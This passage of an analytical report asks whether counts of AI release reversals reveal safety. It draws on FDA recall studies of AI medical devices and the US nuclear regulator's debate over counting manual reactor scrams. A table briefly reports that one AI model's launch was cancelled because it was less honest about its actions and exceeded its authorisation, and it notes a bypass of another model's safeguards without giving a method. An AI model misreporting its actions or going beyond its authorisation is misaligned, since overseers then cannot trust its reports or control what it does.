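Some other steps fit the definitions but are not evidence about safety. In July 2026, OpenAI combined several products in a redesigned ChatGPT app, but soon restored the old interface because users found the new one confusing. It had shut down its video app Sora that March, after high running costs and trouble keeping users. Forristal, in *The AI graveyard*, lists both as commercial disappointments. Since the ChatGPT change counts as a rollback and the Sora shutdown as a withdrawal, a regulator interested in safety would have to exclude them by cause.

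### Reversals since October 2026

Google made the clearest reversal of the following months. In August, it had added Gemini to Classroom, its app for schools, and switched the feature on by default in schools that already used Gemini. About three months later, it announced that it would turn off Gemini and its other AI features by default for all pupils up to the end of secondary school, starting in the United States. School administrators can turn them back on. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega reports in *Google изключва ИИ от училищните акаунти и лаптопи* that schools keeping AI off also lose Google Search, because Google has built AI into Search.

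Google acted after New York's mayor accused it of forcing AI on public schools and two senators asked why the features were on by default. New York's schools had already disabled Gemini on their laptops. Nobody ordered Google to act, but political pressure clearly influenced its decision. The dispute was over whether schools should choose for themselves, which better testing of the model would not have settled. The reversal is better evidence of how Google chose its default settings than of whether Gemini was fit to release.

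On October 29, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less flattery. The addendum to the model's system card, which OpenAI published the same day, shows that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of the measures it used. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), published four days later, reports no rollback. It gives several other scores from the addendum, all of which fell:

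| Test (higher is better) | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The drop on the last test is probably not due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's was similar, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, just enough to be statistically significant. OpenAI may still have made a reasonable trade, since the updated model makes fewer factual errors than the one free users had in August. But it knowingly released an update that was worse in several ways users would care about. A count of reversals would omit both that release and OpenAI's decision one month earlier to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra for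 being worse in other ways.

Anthropic's latest pause would not appear in a simple count either. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident caused the training delay. The pause applies to future models, so existing users lost nothing. Anthropic did not abandon a particular model, so the pause isn't a cancelled launch.

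The table sorts these cases by who decided, why, and whether users had access.

| Case | Who decided | Why | Did users have access? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to everyone | A bypass of the model's safeguards | Yes | Suspension, largely forced |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Less honest about its actions; exceeded its authorisation | No | Cancelled launch |
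| GPT-4o removed, August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 replaced it | Yes | Retirement |
| GPT-4o restored, August 2025 | OpenAI, after users protested | Preference and attachment | Yes, until the removal | Undoing of a retirement |
| ChatGPT redesign, July 2026 | OpenAI, after users complained | Confusing interface | Yes | Rollback with no safety defect |
| Sora, March 2026 | OpenAI | High costs and too few returning users | Yes | Withdrawal with no safety defect |
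| AI in pupils' Google accounts, late 2026 | Google, under political pressure | Schools wanted control | Yes | Feature pause by default, voluntary |
| GPT-6 Luna update, October 2026 | OpenAI | Shorter answers and less flattery, despite more factual errors | Yes | No reversal reported |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Anthropic | More time for safety work | Not to the new models | Delay before release |

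## Recalls of medical devices and drugs as evidence about pre-market review

AI developers have reversed so few releases that outsiders can do little more than study them one at a time, whereas medicine has thousands of recalls. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of the devices it has allowed onto the market, summaries of the evidence for them and a database of recalls, so researchers can test whether products with little supporting evidence are recalled more often. A medical recall is the correction or removal of a product already on the market, so it covers repairs as well as withdrawals. The FDA puts recalls with the greatest potential for harm in class I and those with the least in class III.

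Most devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires laboratory tests but no clinical trial. The riskiest devices, such as implantable pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial.

### AI devices with no reported clinical validation

The closest medical parallel to an AI model is a medical device that uses AI, such as software that looks for disease in scans. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). They sorted the devices by the type of clinical validation reported in the FDA's summary: none, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial, which follows patients forward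 in time. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, and errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of those recalls.

After adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, Lee and colleagues found an odds ratio for recall of 2.8 for devices with no reported validation compared with validated devices. If manufacturers recall 4 of every 100 validated devices, this ratio implies that they recall about 10 of every 100 devices with no reported validation. There is clearly an association, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 4.7, which corresponds to between about 6 and 16 recalls per 100 devices in this example.

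Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that he considers the lack of clinical testing one of the most important drivers of the recalls. He suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the manufacturer had published no clinical data or other proof that the device works in practice.

The data only partly support that causal reading. A manufacturer may have tested a device in ways that the FDA's summary doesn't mention. Devices without validation may also differ from the others in ways that the study's adjustment missed. For example, the study did not adjust for whether a device includes hardware, which mattered a great deal in later research.

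The number of recalls per device is a weaker measure than the odds ratio. Recalled devices with no validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for those with some validation. But the standard deviation in the first group was 5.1, so a few devices with many recalls must account for much of its average. One problem can also produce several entries in the database. The odds ratio avoids this because it counts each device once, however many recalls it had.

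### How soon the recalls came

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues say this is about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, citing *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021). Different follow-up periods may explain part of the gap. Dubin and colleagues followed their devices for 2 to 12 years, whereas some of the AI devices had been on sale for less than two, and a device that new can only have had early recalls.

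Lee and colleagues also plotted the time to each device's first recall, using a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up. By that measure, 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and another 1.7% over the two years after that. So recalls tend to come early. One would expect this if many faults were already present at clearance, though manufacturers may also watch new products more closely.

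The study excluded software updates that were not labeled as recalls. A manufacturer that sends customers a corrected version of its software may therefore have no recalls on record. The true number of corrections is probably higher than 182, and nobody knows whether including the missing ones would strengthen or weaken the link with limited testing.

### Why public companies had more recalls

Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.9 (confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch sooner, and they call for further study.

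That explanation fits the share of recalled devices that had no validation, which was 40% for private companies, 77.7% for established public companies and 96.9% for smaller public ones. However, the 5.9 already accounts for whether the FDA's summary reported any validation, so haste would have to explain it in some other way, perhaps through weaker trials or careless design.

Better detection could produce the same result. A device used in thousands of hospitals has more users to notice a fault than one used in only a dozen, and a large company may have more staff to investigate complaints. Both would raise d, the chance of detection in the earlier model, even if the products were equally good. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for how many units each company had sold. A regulator comparing ChatGPT with a small competitor's chatbot would face the same uncertainty on a larger scale.

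### A second analysis of nearly the same devices

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. Only three months later, in a list with 47 more products, Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices. The extra time and products probably don't explain the whole difference, so the two teams may have matched devices to recalls differently, even with an official register to work from.

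The recall rates look much like the earlier finding:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

These counts give an odds ratio of about 3.2 for devices with no study compared with those that had one, close to the 2.8 from Lee and colleagues. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but it is not independent confirmation because the two studies cover mostly the same devices. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool that predicts recalls, is not independent confirmation either, because it uses the dataset from Lee and colleagues. Its strongest predictor was the number of patients in a device's clinical trials. The paper presents this as agreement between two independent methods, but even if the methods are independent, they use the same data.

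Ren and colleagues then fitted a statistical model with more than 30 possible explanations for a recall. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices with a reported study. This means that, among devices not yet recalled, manufacturers recalled those with missing information at an estimated 39% higher rate.

The 95% credible interval for that estimate is 0.84 to 3.52, meaning that if the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. Missing information could therefore be associated with a recall rate anywhere from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, including no difference (a ratio of 1).

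Ren and colleagues nevertheless report an increased risk, because they had decided to do so whenever their model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. This rule allows up to a 20% chance that the effect is absent or runs the other way. It is also easy to meet by chance when many factors are tested. In a simple model, about 40% of irrelevant factors would meet it in one direction or the other. Ren and colleagues' model pulls weak effects towards zero, which should lower that figure, but 43 recalls are very few for testing 30 factors.

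The paper calls missing information one of the most significant factors, although 1.39 is the smallest of the eight increases it lists. Only two of the eight have credible intervals entirely above 1. The clearer of the two is for products that combine software with a physical device, which had 4.45 times the hazard of software sold alone (credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). The list also omits devices known to have had no study, although they had the highest recall rate in the table.

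### Why the link shrank

The threefold difference in the raw data shrank to 39% in the model, and that estimate is doubtful. Hardware may explain some of the original difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. If products with hardware were less likely to have clinical studies, some of the apparent benefit of a study would actually come from having fewer parts that can break.

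The model may also have removed part of a real effect, because it adjusted for whether users had reported problems with the device and whether the manufacturer had issued a safety notice in Europe. Poor testing would cause recalls largely by letting through faults that lead to such reports and notices. The model also shrinks weak effects towards zero, so the estimate of 1.39 could understate the full effect of poor testing as easily as overstate it.

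The existence of a study is also a crude measure of how well a manufacturer tested its product, because a large trial in several countries and a small one in a single clinic would both count. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied the list of devices for Ren and colleagues, found details of the study's design for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study.

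The low recall rate for standalone software may partly reflect how manufacturers repair it. A faulty program may need only an update instead of the engineer's visit that a faulty scanner needs, and that update might never enter the recall database. AI models resemble standalone software, so a register of only formal recalls could make them look safer than they are.

### The stricter route had more recalls

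Dubin and colleagues followed every device that received premarket approval or 510(k) clearance from 2008 to 2017 through the end of 2019. They found that devices with premarket approval were recalled more often than those with 510(k) clearance, although they should be recalled less often if pre-market testing prevents recalls.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
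| Share with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share with a class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

Devices with premarket approval had a hazard of recall 2.74 times as high and a hazard of class I recall 7.30 times as high. Both confidence intervals are well above 1.

Earlier research had mostly reached the opposite conclusion because it looked only at recalled devices. About 97% of the recalled devices in this study had 510(k) clearance, but so did 99% of all the devices, so the 97% figure does not show that cleared devices were more likely to be recalled. Anyone who studies only the AI releases that developers reversed will make the same mistake.

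A higher recall rate among devices with premarket approval doesn't show that clinical trials cause recalls either. The FDA requires premarket approval for devices that could do the most harm, so these devices differed from the others before anyone tested them. A fault in a pacemaker can kill, and its manufacturer will presumably recall it for a defect that would be tolerable in a wheelchair. Devices with premarket approval are also more often subject to further studies and surveillance once on sale, so their faults are more likely to be found. Both differences increase recalls and could easily hide any benefit of the trials. The data can't show how large that benefit is, because the same device doesn't go through both review routes.

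Recall rates also vary by product type within a single review route. Nearly all radiology and physical medicine devices had 510(k) clearance, yet manufacturers recalled 16.1% of the radiology devices and 2.6% of the physical medicine devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* reports recall rates of 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment and 14.6% for implants, although there were only 41 implants. A company that makes scanners will tend to have more recalls than one that makes exercise equipment, however carefully each tests its products.

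AI models similarly differ in risk. Claude Fable 5's abilities drew the scrutiny that led to its suspension, and a weaker model with hardly any safeguards might never have been suspended. If regulators ranked developers by their number of reversals, they would probably penalise those with the most capable models, even if those developers tested most thoroughly.

### What a recall register leaves out

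Dubin and colleagues also had to decide what counted as one device. A manufacturer can change a product with premarket approval by filing a supplement, and the FDA lists any later recall under the original approval. They counted only original approvals, and 5.2% of those had a class I recall. An earlier study covering a similar period reported class I recalls for only 0.45% of nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval. Dubin and colleagues think that study probably counted supplements as separate devices, which could account for most of the elevenfold difference, much as the definition of a release changed the rate for GPT-4o.

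Recall data understate some of the most serious cases. Bayer voluntarily withdrew its sterilisation implant Essure without a formal recall, so the device would count as a success. The recall of DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant was only class II, but Dubin and colleagues judge that the implant did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler that was cleared in the same year and had a class I recall.

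Nearly a third of the recalled devices were recalled more than once. The researchers did not know the reasons for the later recalls and warn against drawing strong conclusions from them. As with Grok, a second recall might mean that the first repair failed, but it might also reflect a new fault. A register would have to record the cause of each recall to distinguish the two.

### A steady withdrawal rate in Canada

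Following one regulator over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different products, but it cannot separate the effect of pre-market testing on withdrawals from the effect of detecting problems after approval. *How safe are new drugs?* covers drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. Manufacturers or the regulator eventually withdrew 4.2% of them, and the share did not differ between the four five-year periods.

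Meanwhile, reports of harmful reactions rose from 4,663 in 1998 to 41,923 in 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. The paper suggests that if surveillance improved while the share of withdrawals stayed the same, pre-market review may have become less strict. Under the earlier model, however, if d rose and withdrawals per approved drug did not, then either fewer defective drugs were passing review or the authorities had become less willing to withdraw them. Surveillance may also not have improved much, and doctors may simply have reported more minor reactions.

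The paper concludes that choosing between the explanations would require Health Canada's internal documents on its approvals and withdrawals. The counterpart in AI is a developer's log of defects.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A better test would compare products that regulators reviewed with different degrees of care but that are otherwise alike. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for such a comparison in a 2008 study of FDA drug approvals. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and in return the FDA aims to decide on most applications by a set deadline. Approvals bunch up just before the deadline. If the deadline makes officials hurry, drugs approved in the final weeks should have more safety problems later.

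Doctors and patients don't know or care how close a drug came to its deadline, so once it is on sale, they should be equally likely to notice and report a problem regardless of when it was approved. This design therefore comes close to holding d constant, which neither the studies of AI devices nor the comparison of the two approval routes could do.

The original study found that 14% of drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning. The FDA then pointed out errors in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed four or five of the warnings but said the FDA's own records had errors too. He released his raw data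 and published corrected figures of 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

The correction cut the ratio between the groups from nearly five to three. The remaining difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but it rests on only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A rough calculation suggests that another five or six safety problems among the other drugs would make the difference statistically insignificant, so a dispute over four or five warnings is serious.

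In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis over a longer period and with more measures of harm, including safety alerts, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees led them to suspect that the problems arose in the last stage of review, when officials settle the wording of the label and the plans for managing risk. If they are right, some of the later warnings were late because the FDA ran out of time to agree on them, even though it may already have had the evidence. OpenAI made a similar error in handling its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

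In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and still contained clear errors, and that the link is "neither robust nor statistically significant" once both problems are corrected. Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study, had reason to defend the agency, but Carpenter and colleagues were also defending earlier work.

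The difficulty of the decision is a plausible confounder. Reviewers may approve an obviously safe drug early and take until the deadline to decide on a doubtful one. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems even if nobody hurried. The deadline effect is best treated as a plausible hypothesis until someone establishes which drugs had warnings and how doubtful each looked during review.

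### Applying this to AI models

None of this research could be done on AI models today, because there is no common register of releases, pre-release tests and reversals. News reports and company posts record some reversals, but few people list the releases that went well. Without a record of those releases, researchers can count the reversed models that were poorly tested but cannot tell whether poor testing made a reversal more likely.

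AI products also change much more often than medical devices. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* identifies software changes as a notable cause of recalls and recommends thorough checks after each change. A prompt edit alone can cause a failure, as it did with Grok. A register with one entry per named model would therefore link some failures to tests the developer had run on a different configuration, so the register would need to record which tests followed each significant change.

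Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems with the recalled devices they studied concerned how people used them. They suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in conditions unlike those in which it was originally tested. These problems are probably even more common with general-purpose chatbots.

With a shared register, researchers could still test whether developers reverse thinly tested releases more often than well-tested ones, which no single developer's record would let them do. If developers reversed 4% of well-tested releases and 10.4% of thinly tested ones (an odds ratio of 2.8), a researcher would need about 510 releases, half of each kind, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten developers with 20 releases a year each would supply that many in about two and a half years, while one developer alone would take about 25 years.

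Comparisons would be fairest between releases by the same developer, because its monitoring and its willingness to reverse a release probably vary less from month to month than they do between companies. A regulator could, for instance, compare updates that a developer finished just before an announced launch date with updates of similar size and risk that had no such date. Before the outcome of each release was known, the developer would have to record the planned date and the tests it had completed.

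## How the US nuclear regulator tested whether to count manual shutdowns

Medical registers show how often companies recall their products, but not whether counting recalls makes companies slower to act. The US nuclear industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), have argued about a similar question since the 1980s. An operator who shuts down a reactor by hand protects the public, but the shutdown adds to a figure that the NRC uses to judge the plant. In October 2000, the NRC began a six-month pilot of a different figure, hoping to remove any reason for operators to hesitate.

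### The scram indicator

A scram is the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the nuclear chain reaction going. Automatic equipment can start one, and so can an operator. The NRC's indicator counts both kinds if the scram was unplanned and the reactor was critical at the time, meaning that its chain reaction was sustaining itself. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

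value = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / critical hours in the last four quarters

Seven thousand hours is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. Suppose a reactor was critical for 8,000 hours in the past year and had three unplanned scrams, two automatic and one manual. Its indicator value is 3 × 7,000 / 8,000, or about 2.6. A fourth scram of either kind would raise it to 3.5.

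| Colour | Value | Scrams in a year with 8,000 critical hours | What it means for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3.0 | 0 to 3 | No extra oversight |
| White | Above 3.0 | 4 to 6 | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | 7 to 28 | The NRC takes specific action |
| Red | Above 25.0 | 29 or more | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

NRC staff set the limit of 3.0 so that about 95% of plants would have been green on past data, so a plant above it is unusual but not necessarily dangerous. They based the two higher limits on computer models of accident risk. At 6.0, the extra scrams add about 1 in 100,000 to a reactor's yearly chance of core damage, and at 25.0 they add about 1 in 10,000.

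The first three scrams of the year don't change the example reactor's oversight, but the fourth may bring in more inspectors. If the indicator does discourage manual scrams, the effect should be strongest at plants one scram short of the limit.

NRC staff checked the original set of indicators against 17 reactors that the agency had already rated. The indicators generally separated the best reactors from the worst but were less effective for those in between. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures agreed most closely with the earlier ratings, more closely than scrams did.

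### The operators' objection in the 1980s

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created to assess itself, raised the concern that operators might hesitate to scram a reactor long before the current indicator existed. In July 1985, its president, Zack Pate, told the NRC that "we cannot afford to have any operator feel concern" about starting a scram he thinks is warranted.

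Pate made a fuller case in a September 1989 letter, which James Taylor, then the NRC's acting executive director, passed on to the commissioners who head the agency (Taylor, 1989, *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*). Pate asked the NRC to stop tracking and publishing the number of manual scrams. He pointed out that aviation regulators do not press airline crews to fly, and he quoted a former NASA safety director who blamed the deaths of many early airmail pilots on pressure from the post office, which wanted to prove that airmail was reliable.

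INPO encouraged utilities to set their own goals for automatic scrams and published the industry's figures. Automatic scrams per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988. But INPO left manual scrams out of its publications because it thought counting them would worry operators.

Pate had only weak evidence that NRC pressure was already making operators hesitate. He wrote that operators had been slow to start a manual scram in several events since early 1988, and that the NRC had emphasised scram trends at most of the plants involved. But he also found that 37 of 61 recent NRC assessment reports mentioned automatic scrams. If the NRC raised the subject at more than half of all plants, it would probably have raised it at most of the plants with delays even if the two were unrelated. Pate acknowledged that the delays could not be directly attributed to NRC pressure.

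He had a better example from maintenance. At one plant, the NRC's regional office had stressed reducing the backlog of repair orders, and staff became reluctant to submit requests for defects they had found. INPO's inspectors then discovered that an exceptionally large share of the defects they identified were missing from the plant's records. Goodhart's law predicts this kind of distortion, and here it occurred in an industry with trained staff and a strong safety culture. However, not writing a repair request is a much smaller step than leaving a reactor running in an emergency.

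### The regulator's reply

The NRC (1989) replied in October that it knew of no case in which a plant had acted unsafely because of the NRC's indicators. This is weak evidence that none had, since an operator who delayed a scram too long to protect a statistic would be unlikely to report it. The NRC had already left manual scrams out of its indicators "in order not to create a hesitancy to scram". It largely agreed with INPO about maintenance, because its staff had found plants manipulating figures such as the repair backlog, especially where they had goals to meet or could be compared with other plants.

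The reply also explains that if only automatic scrams count, a plant can improve its figure by shutting the reactor down by hand just before the automatic equipment would. The figure would then fall while the number of dangerous events stayed the same or rose. The NRC had seen one possible instance of this.

That kind of gaming would distort the statistic, but it would at least encourage operators to shut down early. Counting both manual and automatic shutdowns gives a more complete figure and removes the advantage of switching from one to the other, but it could encourage operators to wait.

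Manual scrams can also reveal serious faults. On February 25, 1983, operators at the Salem 1 reactor scrammed it by hand because the water level in a steam generator was low. Investigators discovered that the automatic system had failed to shut the reactor down, and that it had also failed three days earlier, the first such failure at a US commercial reactor of that type. Operators had scrammed the reactor by hand that time too. Both manual scrams kept the reactor safe, but the first hid the fault because the plant did not examine the event closely enough to notice it.

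### The commissioners' votes in 2000

By early 2000 the NRC had changed its position and planned to count manual and automatic scrams together in the Reactor Oversight Process, due to begin on April 2. On March 13, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, asked the agency to leave manual scrams out.

Between March 22 and April 11, all five commissioners voted to start the new process. They accepted including manual scrams for the time being but supported further work on the issue. The NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000), dated May 17, records their votes.

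Their reasons differed. Chairman Richard Meserve did not want to change an indicator just before it was introduced, partly because the thresholds would then need adjusting too. Commissioner Merrifield recalled a meeting a year earlier at which representatives of the NRC's staff, NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had agreed that manual and automatic scrams were equally significant for risk. None of them had mentioned hesitation, and the many plant managers he had since asked about it had expressed no concern either. Commissioner Diaz was more sympathetic to the industry and wanted the NRC to focus on why operators scrammed reactors, not just how often.

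Merrifield's first point does not answer the objection, because manual and automatic scrams can be equally informative about a plant's condition even though only the manual ones depend on a person's decision. His conversations with managers are more relevant, but operators would feel pressure from managers, and he does not mention asking operators. NEI also had an interest in the outcome, because leaving out manual scrams would have lowered its members' figures.

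The votes did not settle the dispute. The NRC's *Initiating Event Performance Indicator Task Force* (2000), a draft charter dated April 12, acknowledges that the indicator could discourage operators from manually shutting down a reactor because they wanted to stay below a threshold. The NRC's *Use of Manual Scrams as Part of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2008) lists a joint letter on the subject, dated May 19, from the heads of NEI, INPO and the World Association of Nuclear Operators. One of the three was Pate, who had moved to the world association since his letters of the 1980s.

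### The replacement that the industry proposed

The industry suggested counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours" instead. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) sets out the definition used in the pilot. An event counted if operators or equipment shut the reactor down in response to abnormal conditions, and the reactor went from critical to shut down within 15 minutes of the first step. Any method of shutdown qualified, including inserting control rods or adding boron, both of which absorb neutrons. Planned tests and normal shutdowns did not count.

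The formula stayed the same, with "shutdowns" in place of "scrams". A reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the year would get no indicator value, because a single shutdown could turn the indicator white.

The new definition still counted manual scrams, because an operator who scrammed a reactor would shut it down well within 15 minutes. The industry presumably hoped that a more neutral name would draw attention to the event rather than to the person who had responded to it. But a new name seems unlikely to reassure an operator who was worried about the plant's total.

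The pilot covered 21 reactors at 12 sites, whose owners had volunteered. From October 2000, the owners reported shutdowns under the new definition every month and scrams under the old one as usual. The NRC had set five criteria in advance for judging the results. It also tested a companion indicator for shutdowns in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. These events are more dangerous than an ordinary scram because reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops.

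### What the pilot found

The NRC announced the outcome in March 2002, in the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002).

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the old and new scram indicators produce different data? | Both captured the same eight scrams in the pilot, but the new one would probably have missed 13 of the 92 scrams reported across the industry in 2000 |
| Are the data on loss of heat removal comparable, and do they match past experience? | The new version captured two events, close to the 2.42 expected; the old one captured neither |
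| Can plants report accurately without much clarification? | No; a simple clarification would have captured six of the 13 missed scrams, but nobody found one for the other seven |
| Does the new indicator reduce unintended consequences without adding others? | No; it did not resolve the concern about manual scrams |
| Does the reporting burden stay about the same? | Mostly, though one of the two clarifications needed could have meant more work for plants |

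The pilot was too small for its identical figures to offer much reassurance. If the new definition misses 13 scrams in every 92, or 14%, a sample of eight still has about a 30% chance of containing none of them. NRC staff found the difference by going back through the reports that plants had filed on every scram in 2000 and checking which scrams the new definition would have excluded.

The NRC does not describe the 13 scrams, but the wording of the definition suggests how some could have been missed. Suppose operators began lowering the control rods slowly and then scrammed the reactor 20 minutes later. The shutdown would not count because it took longer than 15 minutes. But the guidance also included any unplanned activation of the automatic protection system, and some of these scrams might qualify that way, so two careful plants could report the same event differently.

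A 15-minute limit might have given operators who had begun a slower shutdown a new reason to delay a scram. The NRC concluded that the replacement would probably increase the potential for unintended consequences, but did not say how.

The pilot's most useful result was that the old heat-removal indicator had missed both events it should have captured, because its definition was unclear. The NRC therefore adopted the clearer definition it had tested, while keeping both of the original indicators. Even with a well-understood physical event and decades of experience, the NRC had trouble writing a definition that plants could apply consistently.

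### Why the pilot could not measure hesitation

The NRC kept the original scram indicator because the replacement would miss scrams and would not remove the industry's concern. The NRC did not show that the concern was mistaken. The pilot compared two definitions of a shutdown, and none of the five criteria required measuring how operators behaved.

The pilot also could not have shown, even by accident, whether the old indicator discouraged manual scrams, because the NRC went on judging the pilot plants by it and set no thresholds for the new one. A manual scram at Salem or Palo Verde counted against the plant as much as it had before the pilot, so any operators who had been hesitating to protect the official figure would have had the same reason to hesitate.

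A pilot that did change the incentive would have needed to be far larger to detect an effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that plants like these would normally have four manual scrams in six months and that the indicator deterred one in ten. The expected number would fall to 3.6, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

The evidence on hesitation is therefore mostly the testimony described above. The industry's organisations considered hesitation a serious danger for at least 15 years without identifying a case they could trace to the indicator. The NRC knew of no such case but had no systematic way of finding one. The maintenance example makes the industry's fear credible, but for manual scrams one can say only that nobody has shown the effect to be large.

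### The share of manual scrams

A more direct test would check whether manual scrams became a smaller share of all scrams after the NRC began counting the manual ones in 2000. If operators became hesitant, the automatic system should have ended some events that operators would once have ended by hand.

The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* describes a public database that could support part of this work. It covers every commercial reactor in the United States since 2011 and links each scram to the plant's report. Users can sort scrams by year, month, plant and site. The listed filters do not separate manual scrams from automatic ones, so a researcher might have to read the reports to classify them. The database also begins 11 years after the change, so a before-and-after study would have to use the reports that plants filed in the 1990s.

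Even a clear drop in the manual share would be ambiguous. Suppose that in one year operators face 40 events that call for a manual scram and act promptly in all of them, while another 50 events trigger the automatic system. The manual share is 40 out of 90, or 44%. The next year, two quite different changes could reduce it to 40%:

- Operators hesitate in four of the 40 events, and the automatic system shuts the reactor down each time. There are now 36 manual scrams out of 90.
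- Better maintenance prevents seven of the events that would have called for a manual scram. There are now 33 manual scrams out of 83.

The first change would be a warning and the second would be good news. Because the data cover only scrams, the share also leaves out the most important events, in which an operator should have scrammed the reactor but did not, and the plant recovered by itself.

A regulator would learn more from reviewing individual events. A plant's instruments record when conditions reached the point at which its procedures call for a scram, and when the operator acted. The NRC wrote in its 1989 reply that its reviews already looked for cases in which operators failed to scram promptly. Comparing operators' delays at plants just below a threshold with those at other plants would test the industry's claim fairly directly.

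### Complicated scrams, from 2007 to 2026

After the pilot, plants kept asking the NRC how to interpret "loss of normal heat removal" in the companion indicator, and in July 2007 the agency replaced that indicator with one for "unplanned scrams with complications". The new indicator counts manual and automatic scrams in which something makes recovery harder, such as a loss of the main supply of water to the reactor or its steam generators. A plant is rated white if it has more than one such scram in four quarters, and there are no yellow or red limits.

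The change added an indicator to separate serious scrams from routine ones. When the NRC tested it on past events, the indicator identified all the scrams that the agency had considered significant, wherever there was enough information to tell. The main scram indicator stayed the same.

In April 2026, NEI proposed abolishing the indicator for complicated scrams. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) argues that the indicator adds nothing, because the main indicator already includes the same scrams and the NRC inspects every unplanned scram, and that it still confuses people. Four of the eight formal questions that plants had submitted about indicators since 2022 concerned this one. The paper also cites recent instructions from Congress and the president to reduce duplication and unnecessary burdens.

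Riti has a good case that the NRC seldom learns anything new from the indicator. An inspector who has investigated a scram already knows whether there were complications. The indicator is more useful to outsiders, who would otherwise see only the number of scrams at a plant and have to read the reports to learn how serious they were.

In 2000, NEI wanted manual scrams removed from the main indicator. Its 2026 proposal argues for dropping the other indicator partly because the main one counts all scrams, manual and automatic. The industry may no longer believe that counting manual scrams makes operators hesitate, or it may have given up on changing the count.

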